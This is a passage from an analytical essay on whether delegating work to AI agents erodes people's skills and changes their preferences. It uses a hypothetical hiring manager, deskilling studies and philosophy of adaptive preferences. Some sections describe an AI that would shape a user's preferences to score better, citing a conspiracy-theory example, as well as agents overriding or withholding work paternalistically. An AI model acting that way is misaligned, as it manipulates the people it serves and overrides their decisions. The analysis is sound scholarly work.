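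The Hospitalist also reports that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. This could be due to chance, since an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that studies of this kind do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5 percent while using it and 36.3 percent after stopping. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. Neither group's rate after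 stopping differed significantly from its rate at the start.

The trial could have missed a moderate loss, though. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss that appears while people are still using AI might fade after they stop. If so, the manager's first few schedules in January could be poor and her later ones as good as ever. But Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection rates without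 AI did not decline after AI came into use, so switching between working with and without AI does not always cause a loss.

### Calculators and older adults

Research on earlier tools gives some reason to expect less harm. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

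The second finding is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because older people with failing memories may give up using computers, which would produce the same association even if technology had no benefit for the mind. The calculator studies are more relevant, but those students had teachers who kept them practising mathematics, and nobody will make the manager practise scheduling while the agent does it.

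Other tools seem to have weakened some of their users' abilities. Margondai and colleagues describe research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. Pilots who used automation largely kept their manual skills but became worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. AI may differ from earlier tools because it can take over reasoning as well as storage or calculation, although Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with limited support.

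All of this evidence concerns ability. Someone who learned long division well with a calculator at hand may still have no wish to do it on paper. So even if the manager keeps all her skill, she might not want to go back to doing her schedules herself.

### When skill and taste change together

People who rely on AI often describe several changes at once. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 about their use of chatbots. One programmer said their coding skills had begun to atrophy because they now spent more time reviewing code than writing it. They also felt pressure to work faster, so hours of unaided work brought little benefit. The first change is a loss of skill, while the second concerns how useful AI is. The study did not test anyone's skills.

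Few respondents seemed distressed at being without a chatbot. One described feeling "slightly distressed". The 74 who considered themselves dependent were asked whether they felt uneasy, anxious or upset without one, and their median answer was 2 on a four-point scale, which is on the side of disagreement. Even distress would not prove that their tastes had changed, since people also get upset when a useful car won't start.

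*Brainrot* treats deskilling and addiction to AI as separate risks, but each could worsen the other. Suppose the manager delegates scheduling because it has come to feel tedious. She then gets less practice and becomes slower at it, which gives her another reason to delegate. Scheduling also seems more tedious the longer she delegates it.

A model needs two states to represent this. Let s be her habit stock, as before, and let q be the share of her scheduling skill that she has lost. In an ordinary period, suppose that the value of doing the work herself, relative to delegating, is

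*4 − 3s − 3q.*

The habit stock builds up and fades at the same speed as in the earlier example. Skill changes more slowly. In each three-week period, q moves a fifth of the way to 1 if she delegates, or a fifth of the way back to 0 if she does the work herself. After the four periods of the busy quarter, s is 0.94 and q is 0.59. Suppose also that in January she does whatever she prefers at that moment, without looking ahead.

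| What has changed by January | Value of deciding | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Only her taste | 1.2 | Takes the work back |
| Only her skill | 2.2 | Takes the work back |
| Both | −0.6 | Keeps delegating |

Together, the two changes stop her from resuming control, though neither would be enough alone. Because she keeps delegating, both continue, and the value of deciding falls towards −2. If the busy spell had lasted only two periods, that value would still have been 0.7 and she would have taken the work back.

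She would also take the work back if she looked ahead. After one unpleasant period in January, the next would be worth 1.2, because both her taste and her skill would have begun to recover.

The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has estimated such a model for people who delegate to AI. The nearest published model may be *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). It also has two slowly changing human states, but both are abilities (reasoning in new situations and accumulated knowledge). A third, faster variable represents AI capability. Under some conditions, a small change removes the stable level at which people keep both abilities. Jolakoski and colleagues stress that irreversible decline remains a hypothesis, and their model leaves out whether people still want to use the abilities they have.

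### Telling the four changes apart

When two changes reinforce each other, a successful remedy can mislead people about the cause. Suppose the manager's firm sends her on a refresher course that restores all her skill. The value of deciding rises from −0.6 to 1.2, so she takes the work back, and the firm concludes that lost skill was the problem. But she would also have taken the work back if her taste had recovered instead, because the value would have risen to 2.2. Both changes were necessary to keep her delegating, so reversing either one is enough to make her stop.

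Researchers would therefore need to measure each change separately. The table shows what they should expect if only one of the four had occurred.

| Test | Taste | Skill | Usefulness | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay people for good results without AI, before and after months of using it | Little change | Worse results | No change | No change |
| Bring back the version of the AI they started with | Still reluctant | Still reluctant | Less reluctant | Still reluctant, if they overrate the old version too |
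| Show them how long they really take with and without AI | Still reluctant | Still reluctant | Still reluctant | Less reluctant |
| Offer unaided work that takes no longer and gives equally good results | Still reluctant | Willing | Willing | Willing, if they believe the offer |

Payment matters in the first test because people who dislike unaided work may not try hard at it. The participants who solved fractions had no financial reason to persist, so reluctance may explain some of their lower performance. The last test measures taste most directly. Researchers could run it by giving people shorter tasks when they have to work without AI, but it would still be imperfect because an hour of unfamiliar work can feel more tiring than an hour of familiar work. Moving the AI's button, as in the earlier test for cues, would help show whether people were reluctant to work without AI or were using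 it out of routine.

METR is considering changes to its study, including higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. These would help it measure productivity by reducing missing tasks. Varying the pay at random would be more useful for measuring willingness to work without AI. If METR offered some developers $50 an hour to work without AI, others $100 and others $150, the share who accepted at each rate would show how much people need to be paid to give it up. Repeating the offers a year later, along with the tests in the table, would show whether that price had risen and how much of the rise came from taste.

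## Is the later preference a mistake, and whose wishes should an AI follow?

Suppose those tests showed that only the manager's taste had changed. In January she can schedule as well as ever and knows how good the agent is, but she no longer wants the work back, and she is content. Philosophers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong here. The answer matters for AI because an agent that tries to do what people want has to act on some version of their wishes, which may change while they use it.

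Her forecast is easier to judge than her new taste. In October she expected to want the work back, and she was wrong, even if her new taste is not a mistake. Becker and Murphy's planner would foresee the change, delegate anyway, and end up with the same taste without having made a forecasting error.

### Identical choices, opposite outcomes

The loss from the error depends on whether the habit made deciding worse, as in the original numerical example, or made delegating better, as in the other version. The table gives the true value of each course of action over the busy quarter and the six ordinary periods after it. Each column has its own zero point, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

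| | Deciding gets worse | Delegating gets better |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps control | 16 | 0 |
| She delegates, then resumes | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| She delegates for good | 0 | 64.0 |

With an α of 0.7, she behaves the same way in both versions. She hands over the work in October, intending to take it back, but in January she leaves it with the agent. This is her worst option in the first version but her best in the second, so her mistaken forecast does no harm there.

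She does the same things in both versions, so researchers cannot tell from her choices which one is true. They would have to ask her to rate her satisfaction, and such ratings have the problems described earlier.

### Does experience settle it?

One view is that her January preference should count because she now knows what delegating is like. John Stuart Mill held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, and in October she had experienced only one.

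She knows from experience how delegating feels, and she is right that the first period of deciding for herself again would be unpleasant. But her belief that she would still dislike it in the spring is a forecast, and in the original example it is false. The dialysis patients made a similar mistake when they imagined life without their illness. So one can accept that her January taste is genuine and still doubt the decision she bases on it.

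Approval after the fact is also weak evidence. The philosopher Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether the person it steered judges it legitimate. Paul and Sunstein objected that if the nudge leads to an experience that changes her values, she may approve only because they changed. Suppose the manager's firm had switched the agent on by default. By January she would be glad it had, but she might be just as glad to be choosing her own team if the firm had never offered her the agent. The firm could not tell from her approval which policy was better.

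### Does it matter that a habit produced the taste?

Others would give more weight to the October preference, because the habit produced the later one. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preference* for a preference that has adjusted to a person's circumstances in this way. Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation may learn to want very little, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well their lives are going. Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women whose societies had taught them to expect less than men. Both proposed judging how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be.

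Unlike the fox, who couldn't reach the grapes, the manager could take the schedule back on any Monday. In Sen's comparison of fasting with starving, both people go without food, but the one who is fasting could eat. The manager is like the person who is fasting as long as she could still do the work well. If she had lost the skill, Sen and Nussbaum would have more reason to object.

Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. A preference that changed because someone learned about an option should survive a return to her old circumstances, whereas an adapted preference tends to reverse. The manager's preference would reverse after a few weeks of making the decisions herself, so by this test it comes from habit. But it would reverse in both versions of the example, including the one in which she is better off delegating, so knowing that it comes from habit is not enough to show that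 it is bad for her.

Her October taste may also come from habit, since she may enjoy choosing her team because she has done it for ten years. If coming from a habit disqualified a preference, that one would be disqualified too. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and that the person's own appraisal should separate the good ones from the bad. But the habit may have changed the manager's appraisal along with her taste, so relying on her appraisal raises the same difficulty.

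### Weighing the selves together

A third view gives neither preference priority. Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) after long deliberation about whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He argues that a person facing such a choice should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves and decide by a weighted average of their values.

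In the January decision, the October self values each ordinary period of deciding at 4, so six are worth 24. The January self values each at about −5.4, for a total of −32.3. If only these two selves count, the manager should resume control when the October self has more than about 57 percent of the weight.

That calculation assumes that both selves measure value on the same scale, which is as hard to check as it would be for two different people. Including her future selves adds another complication, because what she does determines which ones will exist. Her April self will like deciding if she resumes and prefer the agent if she doesn't, so in either case she would be content with the choice she had made.

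*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) gives one reason for choosing some weights over others. Parfit argued that a person's earlier and later selves can be more or less psychologically connected, and that past commitments bind less when the connection is weak. After three months the manager has nearly the same memories, projects and character, so her October plan should keep most of its force, while a plan she made twenty years ago would keep less.

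She might also have a preference about her own preferences, such as wanting to be a manager who cares about choosing her own staff, even though in January she does not feel like doing it. This would be a reason to resume control. Pettigrew does not think such higher-order preferences solve the general problem, and months of delegating could change them too.

### Could she have assessed the choice at all?

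The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this kind of comparison fails for some choices. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, her reasons are that people do not know in advance what the experience will be like and that it will change how they value things. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Paul suggests that people can still choose such an experience rationally if they do so to discover what it is like.

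Handing over a schedule seems too small a change for Paul's argument to apply. The manager has probably delegated work to human assistants, and she can try the agent for a week. The argument fits better if someone plans to let an AI make most of her decisions, at work and at home, for many years.

Chang replies in *Transformative Choices* that the choices Paul describes raise no special difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. The manager's earlier gamble on whether delegation would change her tastes shows how such a theory could handle her uncertainty. She needs only to assign reasonable odds and values to the possibilities, not to know how she will feel. Paul would doubt that she could assign those values before having the experience.

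In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) distinguish two problems that the manager also faces. First, she may lack good evidence about what delegating will be like. Second, even if she foresees how her preferences will change, she still has to decide whether to count only her present ones. Better forecasting would help only with the first problem.

On Paul's view, the manager made a mistake in October by relying on a forecast of her own preferences, even if no better forecast was available. If she had delegated to find out what it was like, she would have made no forecast that could be wrong. But she might still have been unable to bring herself to stop delegating afterward.

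### What an obedient agent would do

An intent-aligned agent that follows the manager's present wishes takes over the work in October and keeps doing it in January. It never disobeys her, but in the first version of the example she ends up with 0 instead of 16.

An agent that followed her October plan would hand the work back in January against her instructions. She would gain 5.5 in the first version and lose 34.8 in the second. Since her choices look the same in both, the agent would have little basis for deciding whether to override her.

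Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing alignment methods usually assume that preferences stay fixed, and so do not specify which request the assistant should follow. They compare eight possible objectives for an AI and find that each either encourages the AI to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious.

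The next table applies four of these objectives to the manager, choosing among the same three courses.

| What the agent tries to satisfy | If deciding gets worse | If delegating gets better |
|---|---|---|
| Her October tastes throughout | Delegate, then resume | Delegate, then resume |
| Her tastes at each moment | Keep control | Delegate for good |
| Her tastes at the end | Delegate, then resume | Delegate for good |
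| Every taste she might have, compared with having no agent | Delegate, then resume | Delegate, then resume |

The last objective, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. They worry that this would rule out any action in many settings. In the manager's case, it permits delegating and then resuming, because she would rather have help in the busy quarter whatever her tastes. Its weakness there is that it evaluates the whole period by one fixed taste at a time, which leaves out the effect of the change in taste itself. An AI following it would therefore recommend a course worth 5.5 when she could have had 16, or 29.3 when she could have had 64.

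Satisfying the manager's tastes at each moment gives the best total in both versions because the totals in the earlier table were calculated that way. Carroll and colleagues show why this is a dangerous goal to give an AI. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but he would if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one lowers the system's satisfaction score by 100 points, and showing him each later one raises it by 100. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. An agent with this goal might likewise encourage the manager to delegate, because a manager who is used to delegating is easier to please.

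They argue that some recommender systems effectively have this objective, and that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to satisfying people's final tastes. These arguments use simplified models with invented numbers. They show that an AI could have a reason to change people's preferences, but they don't measure how often real systems do so.

Following a person's original wishes can also go badly. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep urging him on. If the manager had told her agent in October never to let her give up hiring, it might hold her to work she had good reason to drop.

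### Would a longer view help?

An AI could also consider how its help will affect someone over months, not only what she wants today. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use *alignment myopia* to mean training AI on people's immediate preferences while paying too little attention to longer-term consequences. A user may rate an answer highly because it saved her effort, but the rating doesn't measure whether a hundred such answers left her less able or less willing to do the work.

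The history of recommender systems suggests that a longer horizon isn't enough. Denton and colleagues describe how companies moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users kept coming back. By that measure, the agent would count as a success in both versions of the example, because the manager is still using it in January.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* compares AI with a good mentor, who eventually stops solving a student's problems so that the student will learn. The comparison suits students better than managers, because a student has asked to learn, while the manager asked for schedules. An agent that withheld the schedules for her own good would be acting on a goal she never gave it. Denton and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and don't want to replace immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of welfare. They ask developers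 to state whose welfare an AI is meant to serve, over what period and by which values, which would make the choice visible but wouldn't remove the need to make it.

It is also unclear whether overriding the manager in January would violate her autonomy or protect it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, wrote that philosophers had hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. An agent that returned the work to her would go against her current instructions to follow a plan she freely made three months earlier. If she had asked it in October to hold her to that plan, the case for returning the work would be stronger.

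### What alignment can correct

Intent alignment helps more with some of the manager's possible errors than with others. An honest agent can report its own mistakes, which would correct a false belief about how good the agent is. It can also tell her that her skill may be fading. If she has present bias and asks for help sticking to her plan, it can remind her of the plan each Monday.

It has less to offer if she mispredicts her tastes. An agent that understood her October wishes would see that she cared about getting the work back and could warn her that she might not want it in January. To estimate how likely that was, the agent would need evidence on what people do after months of delegating, which is still missing.

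A similar disagreement has arisen over society as a whole. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) traces the term "gradual disempowerment" to Kulveit and others (2025), who argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. As AI replaces that participation, institutions lose their reason to serve people, and competition removes those that hold back from using AI this way. On this account, making each AI do what its designer intends would not stop the process.

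Some critics reply that aligned AI would prevent such an outcome. People who disliked where things were heading could ask their assistants what was going to happen and what to do about it, and the assistants could help them coordinate with others. This is a good reply if people are drifting towards something they don't want. But it assumes that they will ask for advice and listen to it. One sceptic points out that Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists whether price controls would harm Venezuela.

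It also assumes that people would still dislike the outcome when they heard about it. A manager warned in October would care about keeping control, but by January she would be content without it. Her answer might also depend on whether the agent first mentioned the pride of choosing a team or the evenings it takes, so even a truthful warning can influence the preference it is supposed to serve.

### From a manager to a firm or a government

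A firm does not have tastes in the way the manager does, and the people who run it change. Suppose she leaves in March and her successor has never used the agent or written a schedule. If the habit was purely personal, the successor would start with a habit stock of 0, value deciding at 4 and take the work back, so staff turnover would free the firm from the trap.

But the manager may have acquired her taste for deciding by doing the job, as people acquire a taste for music by listening to it. A successor who has never picked a team might not feel that anything is missing. In that case the successor's preference has not changed, and she has no earlier wishes that conflict with it. The firm can consult the previous manager's wishes, but they count for less in decisions about the successor than her own earlier wishes would.

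Firms also develop something like a habit in how they organize work. By March, this one may have dismissed the assistant who used to sort applications and shortened its hiring round from six weeks to one. These changes make resuming control more expensive for anyone who takes the job, regardless of what she enjoys. Economists could represent them with a stock that builds up and fades, but they are costs rather than changes in preference, so a firm that failed to foresee them would not have projection bias in the sense used here.

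An intent-aligned agent's behavior also depends on who its principal is. If the agent works for the firm, it will side with the firm when the firm prefers the agent's hiring choices but the new manager wants to choose her own staff. Kulveit and others' argument does not require the firm to prefer the agent's choices. The firm might forecast everything correctly, wish that no company delegated hiring, and still delegate because its competitors do.

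For governments, a further question is whether people could take back control if they wanted to. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument point to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the state spends it. Critics answer that the monarchy's decline was neither smooth nor unnoticed, since Charles I fought to keep his power and was executed. That history is a better example of rulers losing power they still wanted than of rulers ceasing to want it.

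The preferences of whole populations could still change over generations. Kulveit and others expect AI to produce a growing share of culture, and culture shapes what people want. Someone who grew up with AI making most public decisions might be content with that and remember nothing else. Elster's and Sen's concerns would apply to her more strongly than to the manager, who at least knew what she was giving up.

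Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to the changing preferences of a group. The same ambiguity would arise there, because an AI serving a country could follow what its citizens want now or what they wanted before the handover. Following the earlier wish holds the manager to her own plan, but in a country two generations after the handover, it would mean enforcing dead people's wishes on citizens who never agreed to them.

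## What helps people decide before their preferences shift?

An agent that hands the work back in January has to override what the manager wants by then. Her firm could avoid this by helping her make a better decision in October, or by agreeing with her in October on how she will take the work back. Either remedy has to suit the error she is making.

### Better forecasts

One remedy for misprediction is to have people recall how they got used to earlier changes. In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) asked whether prompting people to consider the focusing illusion or emotional adaptation improves their predictions. In the experiments described earlier, only the prompts about adaptation helped. Ubel reports that such an exercise raised the value the public placed on life with paraplegia, both on a rating scale and when people had to weigh one group of patients against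 another. Because the value rose on both measures, the exercise probably did more than change how people used a scale.

The manager could do the exercise in a few minutes by recalling how she felt a month and then a year after giving up another task, such as payroll. In the original numerical example, reducing her α from 0.7 to 0.5 would lead her to keep control in October. The same reduction in January would not change her decision, because by then she takes the work back only if her α is below about 0.15.

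Such prompts could also do harm. Peeters, Smith and colleagues found that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly but reported little improvement. A reminder about adaptation might make that error worse. The prompts also address how people will feel, but not what they will choose. A manager who remembers how well she adapts might conclude that she will be happy with the agent, and delegate more readily without considering whether she will want the work back. The firm should ask her about both.

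She could also consult managers who delegated a year ago, since knowing a paraplegic seemed to help people foresee adaptation. But someone used to the agent may misjudge what going back would be like, as the dialysis patients misjudged what being healthy would be like. She would learn more by asking these managers what they had planned and what they then did. If nine out of ten meant to take the work back and only two did, she has good reason to doubt her own plan. She would need to hear from everyone who delegated, including those who have since stopped using the agent.

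A *cooling-off period* makes people wait before a decision takes effect, or lets them cancel soon afterwards. Waiting helps if a temporary feeling passes in the meantime. But if the manager wrongly hands over the work in her first busy week and has to confirm her choice two weeks later, she will still be busy and make the same mistake. The firm would do better to ask her once in a quiet week and once in a busy one, then show her both answers before the agent starts.

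A right to cancel after the agent has started would help even less. Her forecast of the value of resuming control turned negative after three weeks of delegation, so she would let the deadline pass. Waiting without the agent would also leave her worse off by 2 for each busy three-week period in which she would have been right to delegate. Nobody appears to have tested cooling-off periods for delegating to AI. Reconsidering also doesn't always improve a choice, as with the office workers who swapped fruit for chocolate when they could choose again.

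### Making January count in October

An inattentive manager needs a reason to act on what she already knows. In the original example, she correctly predicts that she will never take the work back, but gives that prediction a weight of only 0.3. She therefore values delegating at 0.7 × 24 = 16.8, slightly more than the 16 she would get from keeping control. If her firm charged her department more than 0.8 at handover, she would keep the work.

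The firm could instead set a binding date for her return. Oddly, this makes her *more* willing to delegate. She now values delegating at

*0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 18.5,*

because the spring she predicts is better than before. She ends up with 5.5 instead of 0, which is an improvement but still far below 16. A return date limits the damage from a bad handover without preventing it, so the firm might want to combine it with a charge. The charge would then have to exceed 2.5.

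If next year's agent turns out to be much better, the manager may be right to stay with it. So in addition to a date for the return, the firm and the manager could agree in October on what would cancel it, such as the agent's shortlists beating hers by a certain margin when judges don't know which is which. The decision would then depend on new facts about the agent rather than a change in her taste.

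The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require phone makers and platforms either to prompt people regularly to set time limits or to introduce default limits that people can change or turn off. Their experiment tested optional limits, which most participants set, but not default ones.

### Flying by hand

Airlines have long experience with people who hand work to a machine and may suddenly have to take it back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has added several manual manoeuvres to the required training for airline pilots, including recovering from a stall and flying without a reliable airspeed reading. For ordinary flights, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, at least periodically for an entire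 departure and arrival. The captain decides case by case, based on the weather, the traffic, the crew's experience and anything else that adds to the workload. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2013) also encourages operators to include manual flying when feasible.

Research on pilots gives some guidance about what to practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found, as mentioned earlier, that manual skills last better than judgment. The pilots' performance on mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that attentive supervision might preserve some judgment.

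For the manager, the equivalent of steering is probably filling in the calendar, which she is unlikely to forget how to do. She would do better to practise choosing between applicants, and could use last year's applications so that her mistakes affect nobody. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* similarly proposes that surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and be tested on it periodically.

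Aviation offers less guidance on preferences than on skills. Its studies and rules concern whether pilots *can* fly by hand, and a captain who no longer enjoys doing so could often find a reason to leave the autopilot on. The rules haven't eliminated dependence on automation either. *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites the 2013 Asiana Airlines crash in San Francisco as a sign that dependence persists even where safety systems are mature.

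If practice is meant to preserve the manager's taste for deciding, its timing matters a great deal. Suppose the firm requires the manager in the original example to do the work herself for one of the four busy periods. If she does it in the third, her habit of delegating recovers in the fourth and she still leaves the work with the agent in January, so she loses 9.5 with no benefit. If she does it in the fourth, she loses more during the practice (10.75), but her habit is weak enough in January for her to take the work back, and she ends up with 4.6. It would be slightly better to let her delegate for the whole busy quarter and make her take the work back in January, when it is less of a burden.

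### Trial returns

People may go for years without trying an alternative that would suit them better. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) examines a two-day strike on the London Underground in February 2014, which closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time. The researchers used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before, during and after the strike.

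Some commuters had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. Of these, Larcom and colleagues report in the 2015 working paper, those who changed their journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others to be using a journey different from their old one on the last working day of the data. Commuters who had to change also cut their travel time by about 20 seconds each way, an average that includes those who went back to their old route.

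Larcom and colleagues calculate that, if these people had been searching rationally, trying the most promising new route for a single day must have cost them more than £380. That seems far too high, so they conclude that commuters experiment too little. In the published version, they conclude slightly more cautiously that search costs *alone* are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

The 5.4-point figure may be too high because changing one's journey during the strike was partly a choice, and people who like variety would be more likely to change both then and later. Comparing people whose usual stations closed with everyone else gives 2.6 points. But this figure may be too low, because the comparison group includes people whose journeys were disrupted because they changed trains at a closed station. The data end eight days after the strike, so they can't show that anyone switched for good.

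The strike probably taught commuters facts rather than changing their tastes. Its effect was larger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that commuters had relied on a misleading map. A short outage could similarly help a manager who has overestimated the agent. But if she dislikes the work because she is used to delegating it, two days of doing it herself would only remind her how unpleasant it is.

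The original numerical example can be used to estimate how long a trial return must last. If her habit fades steadily within each three-week period and her α is 0.7, then after one or two weeks back in control she would still expect to be worse off by continuing, and would return the work to the agent. After three weeks she would keep it. Six weeks would be enough whatever her α, because by then she would prefer deciding. These lengths depend on how fast the habit fades, which nobody has measured for delegation.

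The social media experiment comes closest to a real test, and about a third of the reduction in use remained in the three weeks after the payments ended. That is encouraging, but it also suggests that a single trial may not have a lasting effect. Meanwhile, the manager has to get through the worst weeks of the return, and forty people have to live with whatever schedules she makes during that time.

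### Agents that leave some of the work

Another approach is to design the AI so that people keep doing the important part of the task themselves. Bastani and others tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints based on teachers' input, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot improved their results during practice by 48 percent and the hint-giving version by 127 percent. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had practised without AI. The hints largely prevented this loss.

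This is stronger evidence for hints than the fraction experiment described earlier, in which participants chose whether to ask for hints or answers. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education (2026)* rightly cautions that avoiding a loss is different from a gain. The hint-giving tutor did not demonstrably make students better at working alone than they would have been without AI. Bastani and others measured exam performance, which can't show whether the students were more *willing* to work alone.

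An agent for the manager could show her ten applications and ask for her ranking before revealing its own. She would practise judging applicants, but she would lose some of the time she delegated hiring to save. She might also ask the agent to stop requesting her rankings. *SafeTutors (2026)* lists giving in to students' pressure for direct answers among the ways AI tutors can undermine learning. Many students would presumably apply that pressure, since *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses (2026)* cites surveys in which 46 percent of science and engineering students used AI as a shortcut to answers.

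Self-reflection tools try to make people notice how they use AI, without changing the AI itself. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) describes a free web questionnaire that asks how often people have let AI replace their own effort in the past two weeks. It gives separate scores for reasoning, creativity, learning and communication, and suggests ways to use AI more deliberately. Alam presents no evidence that the scores are reliable or valid, and says that awareness alone does not appear to protect people. Alam also describes an alternative, the Offloading Score, which uses activity logs to estimate how much effort someone has handed over. Its developers validated it with 40 programmers.

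PAUSE includes questions about how people behaved before they used AI. The manager's memory of her old tastes may be unreliable by January, so she would do better to write down in October how much she enjoys choosing her team. She could then reread the note as a reminder, though she may well feel nothing.

### Who would agree to be bound?

The people who most need these remedies may not look for them. A manager with projection bias expects to want her delegated work back, so she would see no value in a rule that requires her to take it back. By January, she would be used to delegating and want to cancel the rule, so it would help only if she couldn't cancel it immediately.

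But the same bias makes it easy to sign her up. In October she sees no downside to a rule that requires what she already intends to do, so she will probably accept it if it is free and her firm has filled in the form. The firm could then make the return automatic and let her cancel it only after three weeks back at work. Whether the firm is justified in holding her to this if she changes her mind is a separate question, but the rule at least leaves the final choice to her.

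The next table compares this rule with two alternatives for the two versions of the example in which the manager behaves identically but the habit affects her differently. Her α is 0.7, and she delegates for the whole busy quarter in every case. As before, figures can be compared only within a column.

| The firm's rule in January | Deciding gets worse | Delegating gets better |
|---|---|---|
| She can choose at once | 0 | 64.0 |
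| She works alone for three weeks, then chooses | 5.5 | 49.0 |
| She takes the work back for good | 5.5 | 29.3 |

After a three-week trial, she makes the right choice in both versions, keeping the work in the first and returning it to the agent in the second. A permanent rule adds nothing in the first version and does great harm in the second, where it prevents her from delegating again when she should.

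Even the trial leaves her 15 worse off in the second version, where she was right to delegate, and only 5.5 better off in the first. On these numbers, the firm should require it only if it is at least 73 percent sure that the habit has made deciding worse. If twelve ordinary periods followed the busy quarter instead of six, she would have longer to benefit from returning, and 34 percent would be enough. A trial therefore makes more sense for someone who will stay in the job for years than for someone about to leave.

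A single rule for everyone would also restrict many people who don't need it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems accounted for an average of 48 minutes of use a day in the social media experiment, but less than 10 minutes for 22 percent of participants and more than an hour for 32 percent. Managers may differ as much in how delegation affects them. The FAA advises airlines against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A firm that required every manager to work without AI for three weeks would have no such evidence for choosing that length.
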